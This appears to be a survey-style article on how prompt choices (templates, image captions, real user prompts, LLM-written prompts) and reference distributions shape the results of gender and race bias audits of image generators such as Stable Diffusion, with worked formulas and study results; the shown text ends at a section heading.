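# Template, Caption and LLM-Written Prompts in Bias Audits of Image Generators

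## What a bias audit measures and what its prompts decide

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or OpenAI's GPT-image-1, turns a written prompt into a picture. The prompt leaves most of the picture open. For example, "a photo of a nurse" does not specify the nurse's sex, age or skin colour, so the generator fills these in. A bias audit measures how often a generator shows certain groups or attributes when the prompt does not ask for them. Most audits so far have looked at gender and race in pictures of people at work, but the method also extends to age, clothing or household objects.

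The main result of a bias audit is usually a single figure. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), for example, reports that 76.4% of 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion showed men. Such a figure depends on both the generator and the prompts, which the auditors choose. In this case they chose 20 occupations, ten that mostly men have held and ten that mostly women have held.

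### From prompt to picture to label

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fairness research, describes a three-part design that most current generators share. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network starts from random noise and refines it into a compressed image, guided at every step by the encoder's numbers. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. If the encoder has learned to place "doctor" close to "man", the skew enters before the second network starts on the image.

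A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture. Each prompt therefore defines a distribution of pictures, and an auditor who wants to know what "nurse" produces has to sample from it.

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps of a bias audit. The team wrote 1,656 prompts around 92 occupations from the US government's standard classification. Some were bare ("a photo of a" plus the occupation), and others added an activity and a place. They ran every prompt with ten seeds on four generators, which produced 66,240 pictures. Auditors then label pictures with either a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, or a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers written questions about an image. Kolli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a language model that also reads images, fill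 in a form of 30 attributes, from apparent gender to camera angle. Three people then labelled 1,200 of the pictures by hand, and their consensus matched the automatic labels about 83% of the time. Finally, auditors aggregate the labels and compare the result with a reference distribution, which is whatever they take as the standard, such as equal shares or the make-up of the workforce.

Labelling alone can distort the result. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two people label 6,000 pictures from three generators dating from 2024 or earlier. In about 12% of the pictures, the labellers could not tell the gender of a main subject because the picture showed a crowd, somebody's back or no person at all. One labelling method that keeps only pictures classified with high confidence discarded four fifths of the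 usable ones. It overstated one generator's skew by 27%, enough to change the ranking of the three.

Discarding unusable pictures also changes the prompt set. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,217 prompts and 200 pictures for each, and dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable pictures. For the generator Flux, 574 of the 575 occupation prompts were kept, but only 395 of the 500 prompts that paired a person with an object. This unintentionally raised the share of occupation prompts from 18% to 21%.

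### How opposite skews cancel

Let *b(p)* be the share of men among the usable pictures for prompt *p*, and let *w(p)* be the weight of that prompt, with all the weights adding up to 1. The headline figure is a weighted average, summed over every prompt in the set:

*B* = Σ *w(p)* × *b(p)*

The generator determines *b(p)*, and the auditors determine which prompts appear and how much each one counts. A prompt that they leave out has a weight of zero. Auditors seldom write the weights down, but their choices still imply them. Averaging over prompts gives each prompt the same weight. Pooling all the pictures and counting the men weights each prompt by its number of usable pictures. An auditor who writes five prompts about nurses and one about mechanics gives nurses five times the weight of mechanics.

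Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator shows 5% men for "nurse" and 95% for "mechanic". With equal weights, *B* is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 95 = 50%, which looks like perfect balance despite two strong skews. If "nurse" has a weight of 20% and "mechanic" 80%, *B* for the same generator is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 95 = 77%, which looks like a clear preference for men.

The mean hides the skews because they are in opposite directions. Measuring each prompt's distance from 50% before averaging reveals them. Both prompts are 45 points away, so the average distance is 45 however the prompts are weighted. Lyu and colleagues use a version of this measure, dividing the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt by the total, then averaging over prompts. The invented generator scores 0.9 on this scale, which runs from 0 to 1. If the signs were kept, its two prompts would score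 −0.9 and +0.9, and the average would be zero.

Real generators come close to the invented one. In Kolli and colleagues' audit, all four generators drew nurses as women in 99% of pictures and mechanics as men in 94% to 100%. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025), which tested two products in the spring of 2024, shows how such opposite skews can cancel out in an average. One product, Ideogram, showed women in 52.6% of its pictures, which the paper calls a fair representation of both genders. But the share was 98.3% for occupations in which more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, and 7.6% for those in which fewer than 10% are. The prompts covered 15 to 20 occupations from each of five bands, ranging from almost all women to almost all men. With a prompt set that symmetrical, a generator that copied a segregated labour market would also show women in about 50% of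 its pictures.

Average distance does not show direction. A generator that gave 95% men for both nurses and mechanics would also score 45 points, but its problem would be different. DALL·E 3, the other product in the Finnish study, leaned toward men in this way. Women appeared in 46.8% of its pictures for the most female occupations and in 3.2% for the balanced ones. The plain mean, about 12.5% women, correctly shows this lean. An audit needs both figures, or better still the share for each prompt, with enough pictures per prompt that chance alone does not push the shares away from half.

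Average distance also depends on how the prompts are weighted when some are more skewed than others. Lyu and colleagues used 100 prompts: 40 named professions, and the rest named personality traits, activities, objects and places. Stable Diffusion XL, a generator from 2023, scored 0.752 overall and 0.907 on the professions, so the other 60 prompts must average about 0.65. An auditor who tested only professions would have reported a considerably more biased model.

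The result also depends on whether the auditor combines occupations before or after scoring them. Kolli and colleagues score how concentrated a set of labels is, from 0 when all labels are equally common to 1 when every label is the same. For the invented generator, this score is 0 if the auditor pools nurses and mechanics first, and about 0.71 if the auditor scores each occupation and then averages. In their data, the two scores moved in opposite directions when they placed people in settings unrelated to their jobs, such as a laundromat or a skate park. The pooled score rose from 0.452 to 0.499, while the average of the per-occupation scores fell from 0.724 to 0.694. They explain that an odd setting pulls different occupations towards a shared default, so the whole collection becomes more uniform although no single occupation does.

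### Where prompts come from

Since the prompts carry so much of the result, it matters how auditors obtain them. Three properties are useful for comparing prompt sets.

*Coverage* is how much of the range of possible subjects, situations and biases a prompt set can test. A set made up only of job titles cannot show that a generator mostly depicts men mowing lawns and women caring for babies. Girrbach and colleagues included everyday activities and found about 3% women for lawn-mowing and 88% for baby care, averaged over five generators from 2024.

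*Control* is how far an auditor can trace a difference between outputs to one known difference between prompts. If two prompts are identical except that one says "nurse" and the other says "mechanic", any difference between their outputs comes from that word or from chance. If one prompt also mentions a hospital and the other a garage, the setting may be responsible.

*Realism* is how closely the prompt set matches the prompts that users send. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) points out that user prompts vary a great deal in length and detail. Many audits, however, use one short sentence throughout.

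It is hard to have all three at once. Each added detail may make a prompt more like a real request, but it also adds another possible cause for what appears in the picture. The five common sources of prompts differ in how they make this trade-off. The caption in the table is a real one from training data, reported in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023). The other examples are illustrative.

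| Source | Where the wording comes from | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A fixed sentence with a slot, which auditors fill from a list | "a photo of a [mechanic]" |
| Image caption | A description that someone wrote for an existing image | "Muscular bearded athlete drinks water after good workout session in city park" |
| Real user | A request that someone sent to an image generator | "my neighbour fixing a motorbike, oil painting, warm light" |
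| Language model | A large language model (LLM) following the auditors' instructions | "A nurse in pale blue scrubs reads a chart beside a hospital window at dawn" |
| Automated search | A program that varies prompts and keeps those with the most skewed pictures | "the proud owner of a small-town garage on opening day" |

The athlete caption shows a problem that grows as prompts become more detailed. An audit of gender bias needs neutral prompts, which do not state the attribute under test. This caption never uses the word "man", but "bearded" almost determines the gender. Such attribute leakage makes *b(p)* a measure of how well the generator follows instructions rather than of bias.

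Automated search raises a separate problem for the formula. *MineTheGap* (2025) uses a language model to drive a search, modelled on evolution, for strongly biased prompts. Because the search selects prompts whose pictures are skewed, the average over them indicates how severe the bias can get, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

### What the result is measured against

A share of 5% men for "nurse" is only a number until the auditor sets it beside a reference distribution. Three are common.

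The simplest reference is equal shares, which the worked example used implicitly. It needs no outside data, so it fits any prompt. The second reference is population or labour statistics. In the United States, women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025, according to the official figures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), and about 4% of car mechanics in the 2023 figures that Gupta and Brown use. The invented generator was 45 points from equal shares on both prompts, but it is less than 8 points from the workforce figure for nurses and about 1 point from the figure for mechanics. An auditor who wants pictures to mirror the workforce would therefore find little bias.

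The choice of benchmark can change which model looks better. Gupta and Brown scored the same pictures against both 50% and the labour statistics. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) are nearly tied in average distance from 50%, at 28.9 and 29.1 points. Against the labour statistics, the newer model does better, underrepresenting women by 20.4 points on average, compared with 27.1 for the older one.

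Labour statistics work well with templates, because the auditor can fill the slot with titles from an official list. The match can still be rough when one title covers several occupations. "Cleaner" might mean a janitor (29% women in the US figures) or a maid (89%), and Gupta and Brown used a blended figure of 46%. "Scientist" covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). The figures also cover only one country, so Leppälampi and colleagues, working in Finland, used Finnish ones.

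The third reference is the generator's training data, which can be used to test whether the generator exaggerates the skew in its training images or only repeats it. Seshadri and colleagues tested two early versions of Stable Diffusion, using 62 occupations and four templates. With the template prompts, the generated images appeared about 12.6 percentage points more skewed than the training images. But people who write captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions with an explicit gender word, against 30% of those showing men. The templates had no such words, so they were not equivalent to the captions. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, the gap fell to 0.68 points. Much of that drop is unsurprising, since a caption that says "female mechanic" specifies the gender, but with the gendered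 captions removed the gap was still only about 2 points.

Captions are therefore better suited to comparing a generator's output with its training data, though templates can still be used to test whether skew in the output rises with skew in the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. For each of some 2,300 words for kinds of people, they compared the share of women in the matching images with the share in pictures that early Stable Diffusion versions made from a template. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. This comparison requires the training data or something close to it, and companies that sell image generators seldom publish theirs.

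For real users' prompts and scenes that a language model invents, neither statistics nor training data can often provide a baseline. For example, no census records the share of women among people who read by a rainy window. Audits then usually use equal shares as the baseline, or they compare two versions of the same prompt.

Choosing a reference does not settle how much deviation from it is too much. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that the literature tends to conflate: bias, target fairness and threshold fairness. Reporting that a generator shows 77% men describes a bias. Target fairness names an ideal, such as equal shares, and measures the distance to it. Threshold fairness adds a rule for passing or failing, such as a permitted margin, and ideally accounts for sampling error. They found that most audits set no such rule and that few defend the ideal they adopt; 50/50 tends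 to be assumed without argument. Their objection seems right wherever someone claims that a model *is* fair, but much weaker for exploratory work, where they too accept a target without a threshold.

Even with a threshold, the verdict depends on the prompts. If a rule requires the share of men to be within 5 percentage points of half, the invented generator passes when its two prompts are weighted equally, with 50% men, and fails when they are weighted 20 and 80, with 77%. If the rule applies to each prompt separately, the generator fails on both.

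## Fixed templates

A template set consists of a carrier sentence, which stays the same in every prompt, and lists of words to put into it. Auditors choose the sentence and the lists separately. Each gap in the sentence is a slot, and the words that go into a slot are its fillers. When a template has several slots, auditors usually cross them by writing out every combination of fillers, so the number of prompts is the product of the lengths of the lists.

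*DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) used an early and very plain version of this design, the template "[person] who works as a/an [profession]". The first slot took "a man", "a woman" or "a person", and the second took one of 83 professions, giving 249 combinations. The study also used the three person phrases on their own, for 252 prompts in all.

The prompts with "a person" are neutral, so they show whom a generator depicts by default. Those with "a man" and "a woman" are counterfactual prompts, which differ in a single attribute and show what else changes with it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of men and women in the same 83 jobs, for example, 35% of the men and 19% of the women wore suits.

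Crossing also reveals effects that an audit would miss if it tested gender and race in separate sets of prompts. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from SDXL Turbo, a 2023 generator. About 51% of the pictures for "tennis player" showed women. Adding "White" to the prompt raised the share to 56%, and adding "South Asian" cut it to 22%.

Auditors also adjust the carrier sentence, mostly to get pictures that they can label. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias* (2023), tried "Photo of", "Portrait of" and "Close up of" before settling on "Photo portrait of", which gave the most realistic results. Naik and Nushi, in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), wanted clearly visible faces. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 did best with "a portrait of a" and Stable Diffusion 1 with "a photo of a", so they gave each generator its own opening. This improved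 the pictures but slightly weakened the comparison, since a difference between the two generators could now come from the openings.

### Changing one thing at a time

Templates allow controlled comparisons because two prompts can differ in only one filler. Any resulting difference in the images has been shown only for that carrier sentence. A later section covers how much the wording matters.

Fixed prompts also make it possible to compare generators. Cho and colleagues ran their set on minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a scale from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women), "singer" scored −0.33 on minDALL-E, +0.33 on Karlo and +0.56 on Stable Diffusion. With free-form prompts, these differences could have come from asking one generator for an opera singer and another for a rock singer.

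Averaged over all professions, minDALL-E scored −0.25 and Karlo −0.22, so their overall lean towards men was nearly the same. But Karlo's average distance from equal shares was 0.35 out of a maximum of 0.5, compared with 0.20 for minDALL-E. Karlo had stronger skews in both directions, which partly cancelled out in its average score.

A template removes differences in wording, but not random variation between pictures. Cho and colleagues made nine pictures per prompt. If a generator is equally likely to show a man or a woman, nine pictures will still split 7–2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time, and the average distance from an even split will be about 0.14. Chance could therefore account for much of minDALL-E's 0.20, but not for Karlo's 0.35. With 100 pictures, the 95% margin of error around an even split is about 10 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 7.

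Templates are easy to reuse, so they suit comparisons of generators from different years. Luccioni and colleagues tested three systems, then ran the same prompts on 11 more, all derived from Stable Diffusion, and found that diversity varied with how developers had adapted that model. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares models by release date and reports that general-purpose and photorealistic ones have become less biased over time. Such a trend means little unless the prompts stay constant or at least change in ways that do not favour the newer models.

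Tests of a commercial product may differ even when the prompts are identical. Luccioni and colleagues could reach DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not tell whether the company was altering their prompts or whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

### Early designs

The first template audits differed mainly in what they put in the slots. Luccioni and colleagues used one list of 146 professions from US labour statistics and another of 68 descriptions of people, which combined 17 terms for ethnicity with four for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person"). They kept the lists separate, since crossing them would have produced 9,928 prompts, and used the images of described people as a reference for measuring the images of professions.

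The audit first generated 2,040 pictures from prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work" and sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters. It then generated pictures for neutral prompts such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician", with 210 per system for that profession, and counted how many most resembled each cluster. One cluster, which came mostly from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender, took in about 40% of all the profession pictures. The method was designed so that nobody had to decide the gender or ethnicity of an invented person, but as a result each cluster is only loosely tied to any group.

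Luccioni and colleagues ranked the professions by the percentage of their US workers who were women and divided the ranking into fifths. In the middle fifth, where women made up 47% of workers, clusters associated with the word "woman" contained 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, 23% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 6% of DALL·E 2's.

Naik and Nushi tested personality traits ("an intelligent person") and everyday situations as well as jobs. The situation prompts took the form "a [situation] in [country]", such as "breakfast in Ethiopia", and covered the two most populous countries on each of six continents. DALL·E 2 showed only men for "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive", while women appeared at least as often as men for "sensitive", "affectionate" and "warm".

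For the situations, the researchers measured how far the pictures for each country lay from those for the same situation with no country named, instead of counting people. Pictures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were the furthest from this default on both generators. Those for Germany were the closest on DALL·E 2, and those for the United States were the closest on Stable Diffusion. The form of the template also mattered, since flags filled the pictures when the researchers tried adjectives such as "Ethiopian" in place of "in Ethiopia".

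Naik and Nushi dropped the fillers "a garbage collector" and "a truck driver" because they tended to produce containers and trucks with few people in them. They also dropped personality traits for Stable Diffusion because over half of the pictures for some traits showed no human. Mostly men do the two dropped jobs, so removing them also shifted the gender balance of the set.

### Many combinations, few subjects

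By 2024, template sets had become much larger. *BIGbench* has 47,040 prompts, nearly 190 times as many as *DALL-Eval*, but they cover 214 subjects, with about 220 prompts for each. The subjects are 179 occupations, 24 adjectives in 12 opposite pairs (such as rich and poor) and 11 sets of social relations (such as husband and wife), with each set counted as one subject.

Most of the growth in the number of prompts comes from combining subjects with protected attributes. Luo and colleagues used nine attribute values (two sexes, three age bands and four races), so prompts that state an attribute, like "an African nurse", outnumber those that don't by nearly nine to one. Only the prompts that state no attribute, roughly 4,700 or a tenth of the total, can show whom a generator depicts by default, while the rest test whether it follows instructions.

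Testing whether generators follow prompts that specify attributes is worthwhile. All eight general-purpose generators failed on "one East Asian husband with one White wife", yet they mostly succeeded with a White husband and an East Asian wife. Neutral prompts answer a different question, so a count that combines both kinds of prompt is a poor guide to coverage. For example, a tenth value for the attribute slot would add thousands of prompts but no new situations.

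*BIGbench* also adds to its templates. Luo and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write extra text for each prompt, describing the surroundings and the person's expression or clothing. This increases variety, but prompts about different jobs may then also differ in setting, which reduces the control that templates offer.

### Everyday life in a template

Girrbach and colleagues, whose audit did the most to widen coverage, built their 3,217 prompts from four lists, each with its own short template. The prompts are as plain as those in *DALL-Eval*.

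| Prompts | Source of the fillers | Template | Women's share across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,405 activities | Phrases in which US crowd workers had described what they had recently done | "a person who is [doing something]" | Widely spread, with many activities near zero |
| 737 places | A standard research collection of scene types | "a person [in/on/at] the [place]" | Mostly low |
| 500 objects | The most concrete of 1,000 common nouns for physical things | "a person and a [object]" | Bell-shaped, with a peak near 40% |
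| 575 occupations | The full US government list | "a person working as [occupation]" | Polarised, with most occupations showing only men |

A language model, Yi-1.5-34B, turned the raw phrases into sentences, mainly by correcting the grammar, for example changing "a person is clean the house" to "a person is cleaning the house". It also affected the content in small ways. It added a preposition before each place, which can change the picture, since a person could be in front of a church or inside it. It also shortened job titles, following instructions that included an example in which "Embalmers, crematory operators, and funeral attendants" became "funeral attendant". The choice of language model seems to have mattered little, since four models gave the same sentences for five sampled activities, except for one missing "their".

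Every prompt came in five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Five generators, two from the Flux family and three from the Stable Diffusion family, each produced 40 pictures per version, or 200 per prompt, for a total of 3,217,000. Only the Stable Diffusion models received the prefix "a high-quality picture of", so the wording differed slightly between the families.

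Software then found each person in a picture, cut out that part and passed it to a model that answered "female", "male" or "unclear". Cropping reduces the risk that the model guesses the gender from a kitchen or a workshop in the background. On 229 human-labelled photographs of single people, it was wrong once. Girrbach and colleagues discarded a picture if it contained no person, if nobody in it had a recognisable gender, or if it showed at least one man and at least one woman. If *F(p)* and *M(p)* are the remaining pictures of women and men for prompt *p*, the female ratio is

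*R*<sub>f</sub>*(p)* = |*F(p)*| / (|*F(p)*| + |*M(p)*|)

which is one minus the share of men, *b(p)*.

All five generators showed men more often than women overall, and largely the same prompts produced mostly men or mostly women in each. Activities with the highest shares of women included crafting (85%), shopping (83%) and parties (83%), while those with the lowest included football (2%), car maintenance (8%) and computer gaming (9%). The only places that produced more women than men were schools, student housing, childcare settings and shops. Skews were milder for objects, with women shown in 77% of pictures of a person with jewellery and 21% of pictures with metal objects.

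Girrbach and colleagues separately examined household chores and money, and found gender skews that a list of occupations would have missed. Indoor housework leaned towards women, with 68% for laundry and 66% for washing dishes, while outdoor work on the house had about 5% women. For prompts about earning or worrying about money, the share of women was 24%. These figures are averages over groups of similar prompts, so they depend on how the prompts are grouped. Lawn-mowing, for example, had about 3% women in the main analysis but about 15% when the team regrouped only the household chores.

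This breadth came from the lists, especially from asking people what they had actually been doing. The sentence form added almost nothing, since "A person who is [doing something]" is no richer than "a person who works as a nurse". All four lists went through the same procedure, so their results can be compared. Occupations were the most polarised of the four groups, and Girrbach and colleagues call them a particularly extreme example of bias amplification. This matters for reading the older audits, because an auditor who tests only jobs will probably find more skew than the generator shows on most other subjects.

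Labour statistics were available for 365 of the occupations. The generators exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of the jobs that mostly men do, depending on the model, but the female majority in only 41% to 63% of the jobs that mostly women do. No comparable statistics exist for the other three lists, so Girrbach and colleagues could only suppose that the generators exaggerate everyday stereotypes in the same way.

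### What the filters removed

Filtering removed 29% of the pictures. It kept about 94% of the occupation pictures, but only 62% of those for activities and 64% of those for objects. The share of occupations therefore rose to almost 24% among all remaining pictures, a larger increase than among Flux's prompts. The filters thus partly undid what the lists had done to widen coverage beyond occupations.

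Many everyday activities involve several people, so the rule against mixed pictures also excludes pictures that are arguably good results, such as a man and a woman cooking together. A prompt such as "a person is kissing their spouse" probably loses most of its pictures this way. The female ratio describes only pictures in which everyone with a recognisable gender has the same one, so it may not generalise to mixed groups.

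Some prompts also contained gendered words. The raw activities were ordinary people's phrases, and some mentioned a son. Only about 2% of the pictures left after filtering for those prompts counted as female. This is partly because a picture of somebody with a son should contain a boy. The filter also removed pictures showing both genders, so it dropped mothers with their sons but kept fathers with theirs. The 2% figure is therefore very weak evidence about which gender the generators tend to give a parent. A neutral template can still produce a gendered prompt, so lists collected from real people need to be searched for gendered words.

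### Fillers with a known distribution

Auditors can also make use of leakage. A surname gives information about race, which would normally disqualify it from an audit of racial bias. But if auditors know the racial make-up of the people who have that surname, they can use it as the reference distribution. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with three templates: "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person with the last name [surname]". US census data give the racial make-up for every filler.

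They chose these three kinds of filler because American courts and agencies already accept them as indirect evidence of discrimination in employment, housing and voting. They used 50 fillers for each template and generated 100 pictures for each prompt, on three generators. Every prompt ended with the same instructions for a standard ID photo, with one person looking at the camera against a clean background. This helps the labelling but rules out findings about settings, clothes or poses.

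For each prompt, Mucher and colleagues compared the racial shares in the pictures, *P*, with the census shares, *Q*, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P(x)* − *Q(x)*|

where the sum runs over the racial categories. The result is the fraction of pictures that would have to change category to match the census. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town is 60% Black, 30% White and 10% Asian, and that a generator shows 20%, 70% and 10%. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4, so 40 pictures in every 100 would have to change.

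Averaged over all 150 prompts, the distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. All three generators came within 0.1 of the census for the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which are each strongly linked to one national origin. They did worse on names such as Charles, where they showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast showed a smaller share of Black people than the census on every prompt where the census share was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore". Using equal shares as the reference could not separate the prompts where the generators matched the population from those where they did not, because people named Chen are not expected to be evenly divided among racial groups.

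Mucher and colleagues picked the fillers that were most common within each racial group, so averages over the 150 prompts don't represent Americans, let alone users. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the pictures. Its agreement with two human labellers was good overall but poor for Hispanic people, a category on which the humans also disagreed with each other. Any labelling error in that category directly affects the distances.

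The known distributions give each prompt its own documented standard, which is hard to get from any other source of prompts. Matching the census is not the same as being fair, though, and Mucher and colleagues do not recommend it as a target. They note that 5% of US lawyers are Black and leave it to schools and other buyers to decide whether pictures of lawyers should reflect that.

### Objections to templates

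A common complaint is that template audits are mostly about jobs. Of the nine earlier audits that Mucher and colleagues list, eight used occupations, one used places and none used surnames. The reply is that this focus comes from the lists auditors chose rather than from the template itself, since official job titles are free and come with statistics. Girrbach and colleagues show that the same kind of sentence can also cover laundry, baseball fields and jewellery.

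But a template can cover only what somebody has already listed, and these lists come from American workers, American job titles and English nouns. Each prompt also tests only one item from a list. An auditor would miss a bias that appears only for a certain job in a certain place, unless they combined the two lists. Combining 575 occupations with 737 places would take more than 420,000 prompts.

Critics also object that the wording is too sparse. Hardly anyone asks an image generator for "a person and a pillow". Naik and Nushi argue that short prompts reveal a model's associations without interference from prompt crafting. They add that this matters when developers reuse a model's internal representations for other tasks, such as classification. Their defence seems right for claims about defaults, because the less a prompt specifies, the more the generator has to fill in and the fewer rival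 explanations there are for the result. It does not support claims about what users see. Girrbach and colleagues' audit uses five words for a person, but this does not answer the objection, because changing the opening leaves the rest of the sentence just as sparse.

The most serious worry is that developers can train against a public template or write rules for it. FairDiffusion, a method tested by Luo and colleagues, shows how simple this could be. It checks the prompt for words in a fixed dictionary, such as "firefighter", and adds a gender or a race in set proportions when it finds one. It leaves a prompt unchanged if the subject is not in the dictionary. FairDiffusion was not designed to cheat audits, but a generator with a similar dictionary of official job titles could do well on every occupation template without improving on prompts about laundry or football. A later section describes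 debiased models that pass template tests and fail on other prompts.

Auditors can respond by publishing the carrier sentence and the method but keeping some fillers secret, or by drawing new fillers for each audit. This is easy with activities, which are practically unlimited, but much harder with occupations, because an audit that uses all 575 official titles has none left to hold back. New fillers also prevent comparison between years unless auditors repeat some of the old ones. Keeping fillers secret does not stop a developer from tuning a model to the short, bare sentence itself.

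## Image captions and prompts from real users

Auditors can reuse existing text instead of writing their own prompts. This text is mostly image captions or prompts that people have sent to an image generator. Captions differ from user prompts in that they describe existing images rather than request new ones.

Image captions and user prompts are worded differently. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a study of recovering prompts from finished images, compares captions of photographs with prompts from two public collections. The captions are full sentences about people, actions and the layout of a scene. The prompts tend to name a subject, then add comma-separated terms for style, lighting and quality. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also found a considerable gap between what users type and the captions in open training data.

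Captions over-represent scenes that people photograph and details that the writer thought worth mentioning. They rarely describe imaginary subjects such as dragons, and they mention a mechanic's gender more often when the mechanic is a woman. User prompts over-represent the tastes of one community, especially those of its most active members.

Neither image captions nor public prompt collections are necessarily realistic for a given product. A tool that makes textbook illustrations may get few requests for the skateboarders in parks common in captions or the fantasy portraits common in public prompts. The realistic source for that tool would be its own users' requests, which outside auditors can seldom see.

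### Finding biases that nobody listed

In template audits, researchers usually choose in advance which attributes to measure. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) uses captions to avoid this. Its method is an example of open-set bias detection, in which the list of possible biases emerges during the audit.

*OpenBias* starts with a collection of captions and uses a language model, Llama 2 7B, to propose possible biases for each one. Each proposed bias has a name, a set of classes and a question. For "A picture of a doctor", the model might propose "person gender", the classes "male" and "female", and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?" The model processes each caption separately, so its proposals overlap. According to the supplement, the team merged biases that shared 75% of their classes and kept those with at least 30 captions.

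Two filters then remove captions that already answer the question. First, the language model checks each caption and rejects, for example, "an image of a large dog" as a test of dog size. Second, the program looks up synonyms for the classes in ConceptNet, a public database of word meanings, and drops any caption that contains a class or a synonym. Both filters look for stated answers and can miss hints, so a caption about a "muscular bearded athlete" might well survive as a test of gender.

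For each bias, D'Incà and colleagues drew 100 captions at random and generated ten pictures from each. A visual question answering (VQA) model, LLaVA 1.5 13B, then answered the question about each picture by choosing one of the classes or "unknown". The researchers left the "unknown" answers out of the statistics.

The last step scores each bias by its normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the classes. If *p(c)* is the share of pictures in class *c* and *K* is the number of classes, the score is

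*S* = 1 + Σ *p(c)* log *p(c)* / log *K*

The score runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single class, like the concentration score in Kolli and colleagues' audit. The reference distribution is therefore equal shares, even for attributes such as the colour of a train, where nobody expects an equal split.

The method computes this score in two ways. The per-caption score, which the paper calls context-aware, uses only the pictures from one caption. The pooled score, which it calls context-free, uses the class shares averaged over all the captions for that bias. Opposite skews cancel in the pooled score, as they did for nurses and mechanics, so it can never exceed the average of the per-caption scores. A large gap between the two means the preferred class changes from caption to caption. In pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, "motorcycle type" scored much higher per caption than pooled, so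 the generator tended to draw one type of motorcycle for each caption, but the type varied between captions. "Bed type" scored high both ways, because the generator nearly always drew the same kind of bed.

The scores have two weaknesses that matter for the ranking. With only ten pictures per caption, chance alone produces some apparent bias. A generator that produced each class with equal probability would still score about 0.08 on average with two classes and about 0.15 with five. The score also depends on which classes the language model lists. Two equally common classes give a score of 0, but listing a third that never appears in the pictures raises it to 0.37.

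### What the captions turned up

D'Incà and colleagues took captions from Flickr30k and COCO, two standard collections of captioned photographs. From COCO, they kept only captions that mention a single person, about 123,000 in all. On three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2 and XL), their method found familiar biases in gender, age and race, but also some that an audit based on a list of occupations would have missed. Stable Diffusion XL tended to make trains yellow, put an Apple logo on laptops and dress people in formal clothes. All its pictures for "A traffic officer leaning on a no turn sign" showed men. For "Small child hurrying toward a bus on a dirt road", it drew a Black child, which the researchers interpreted as a link between race and poverty.

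The method has no fixed list of biases, but it proposes only biases related to subjects that the captions mention. Flickr30k yielded more biases about objects than COCO, which the team had filtered for captions that mention people. FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, has no captions, so a model had to write them first. The method then proposed biases about nose piercings, beards and hair length.

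The researchers checked the VQA model's labels against FairFace, a classifier trained on a demographically balanced set of faces. For images that Stable Diffusion XL generated from COCO captions, the two agreed 93% of the time on gender, 72% on age and 56% on race. The race scores therefore deserve much less trust than the gender scores.

Fifty-five people also looked at sets of ten pictures, chose the most common class and rated the strength of the bias. The method's scores differed from their ratings by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its most common class matched theirs in 67% of cases. This is moderate support for the method, since it can get the strength roughly right even when it picks the wrong class.

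As a further check, the team put 36 professions into four simple template sentences and compared the measured gender skew with figures from Gandikota and colleagues' work on editing image generators. On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (completely one-sided), the average discrepancy was 0.20, which the supplement describes as high alignment. The figures were close for nurses (0.94 against 0.99), but not for doctors (0.23 against 0.78) or cooks (0.00 against 0.82). Differences in wording may explain part of the discrepancy.

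D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that the language model and the VQA model have biases that can affect both the proposals and the labels. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* that fixed questions make the method partly closed, because the VQA model can find only what somebody has asked about. The same applies to TIBET, a related method covered in a later section. Looking at the images before choosing the questions would help.

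### A test with planted biases

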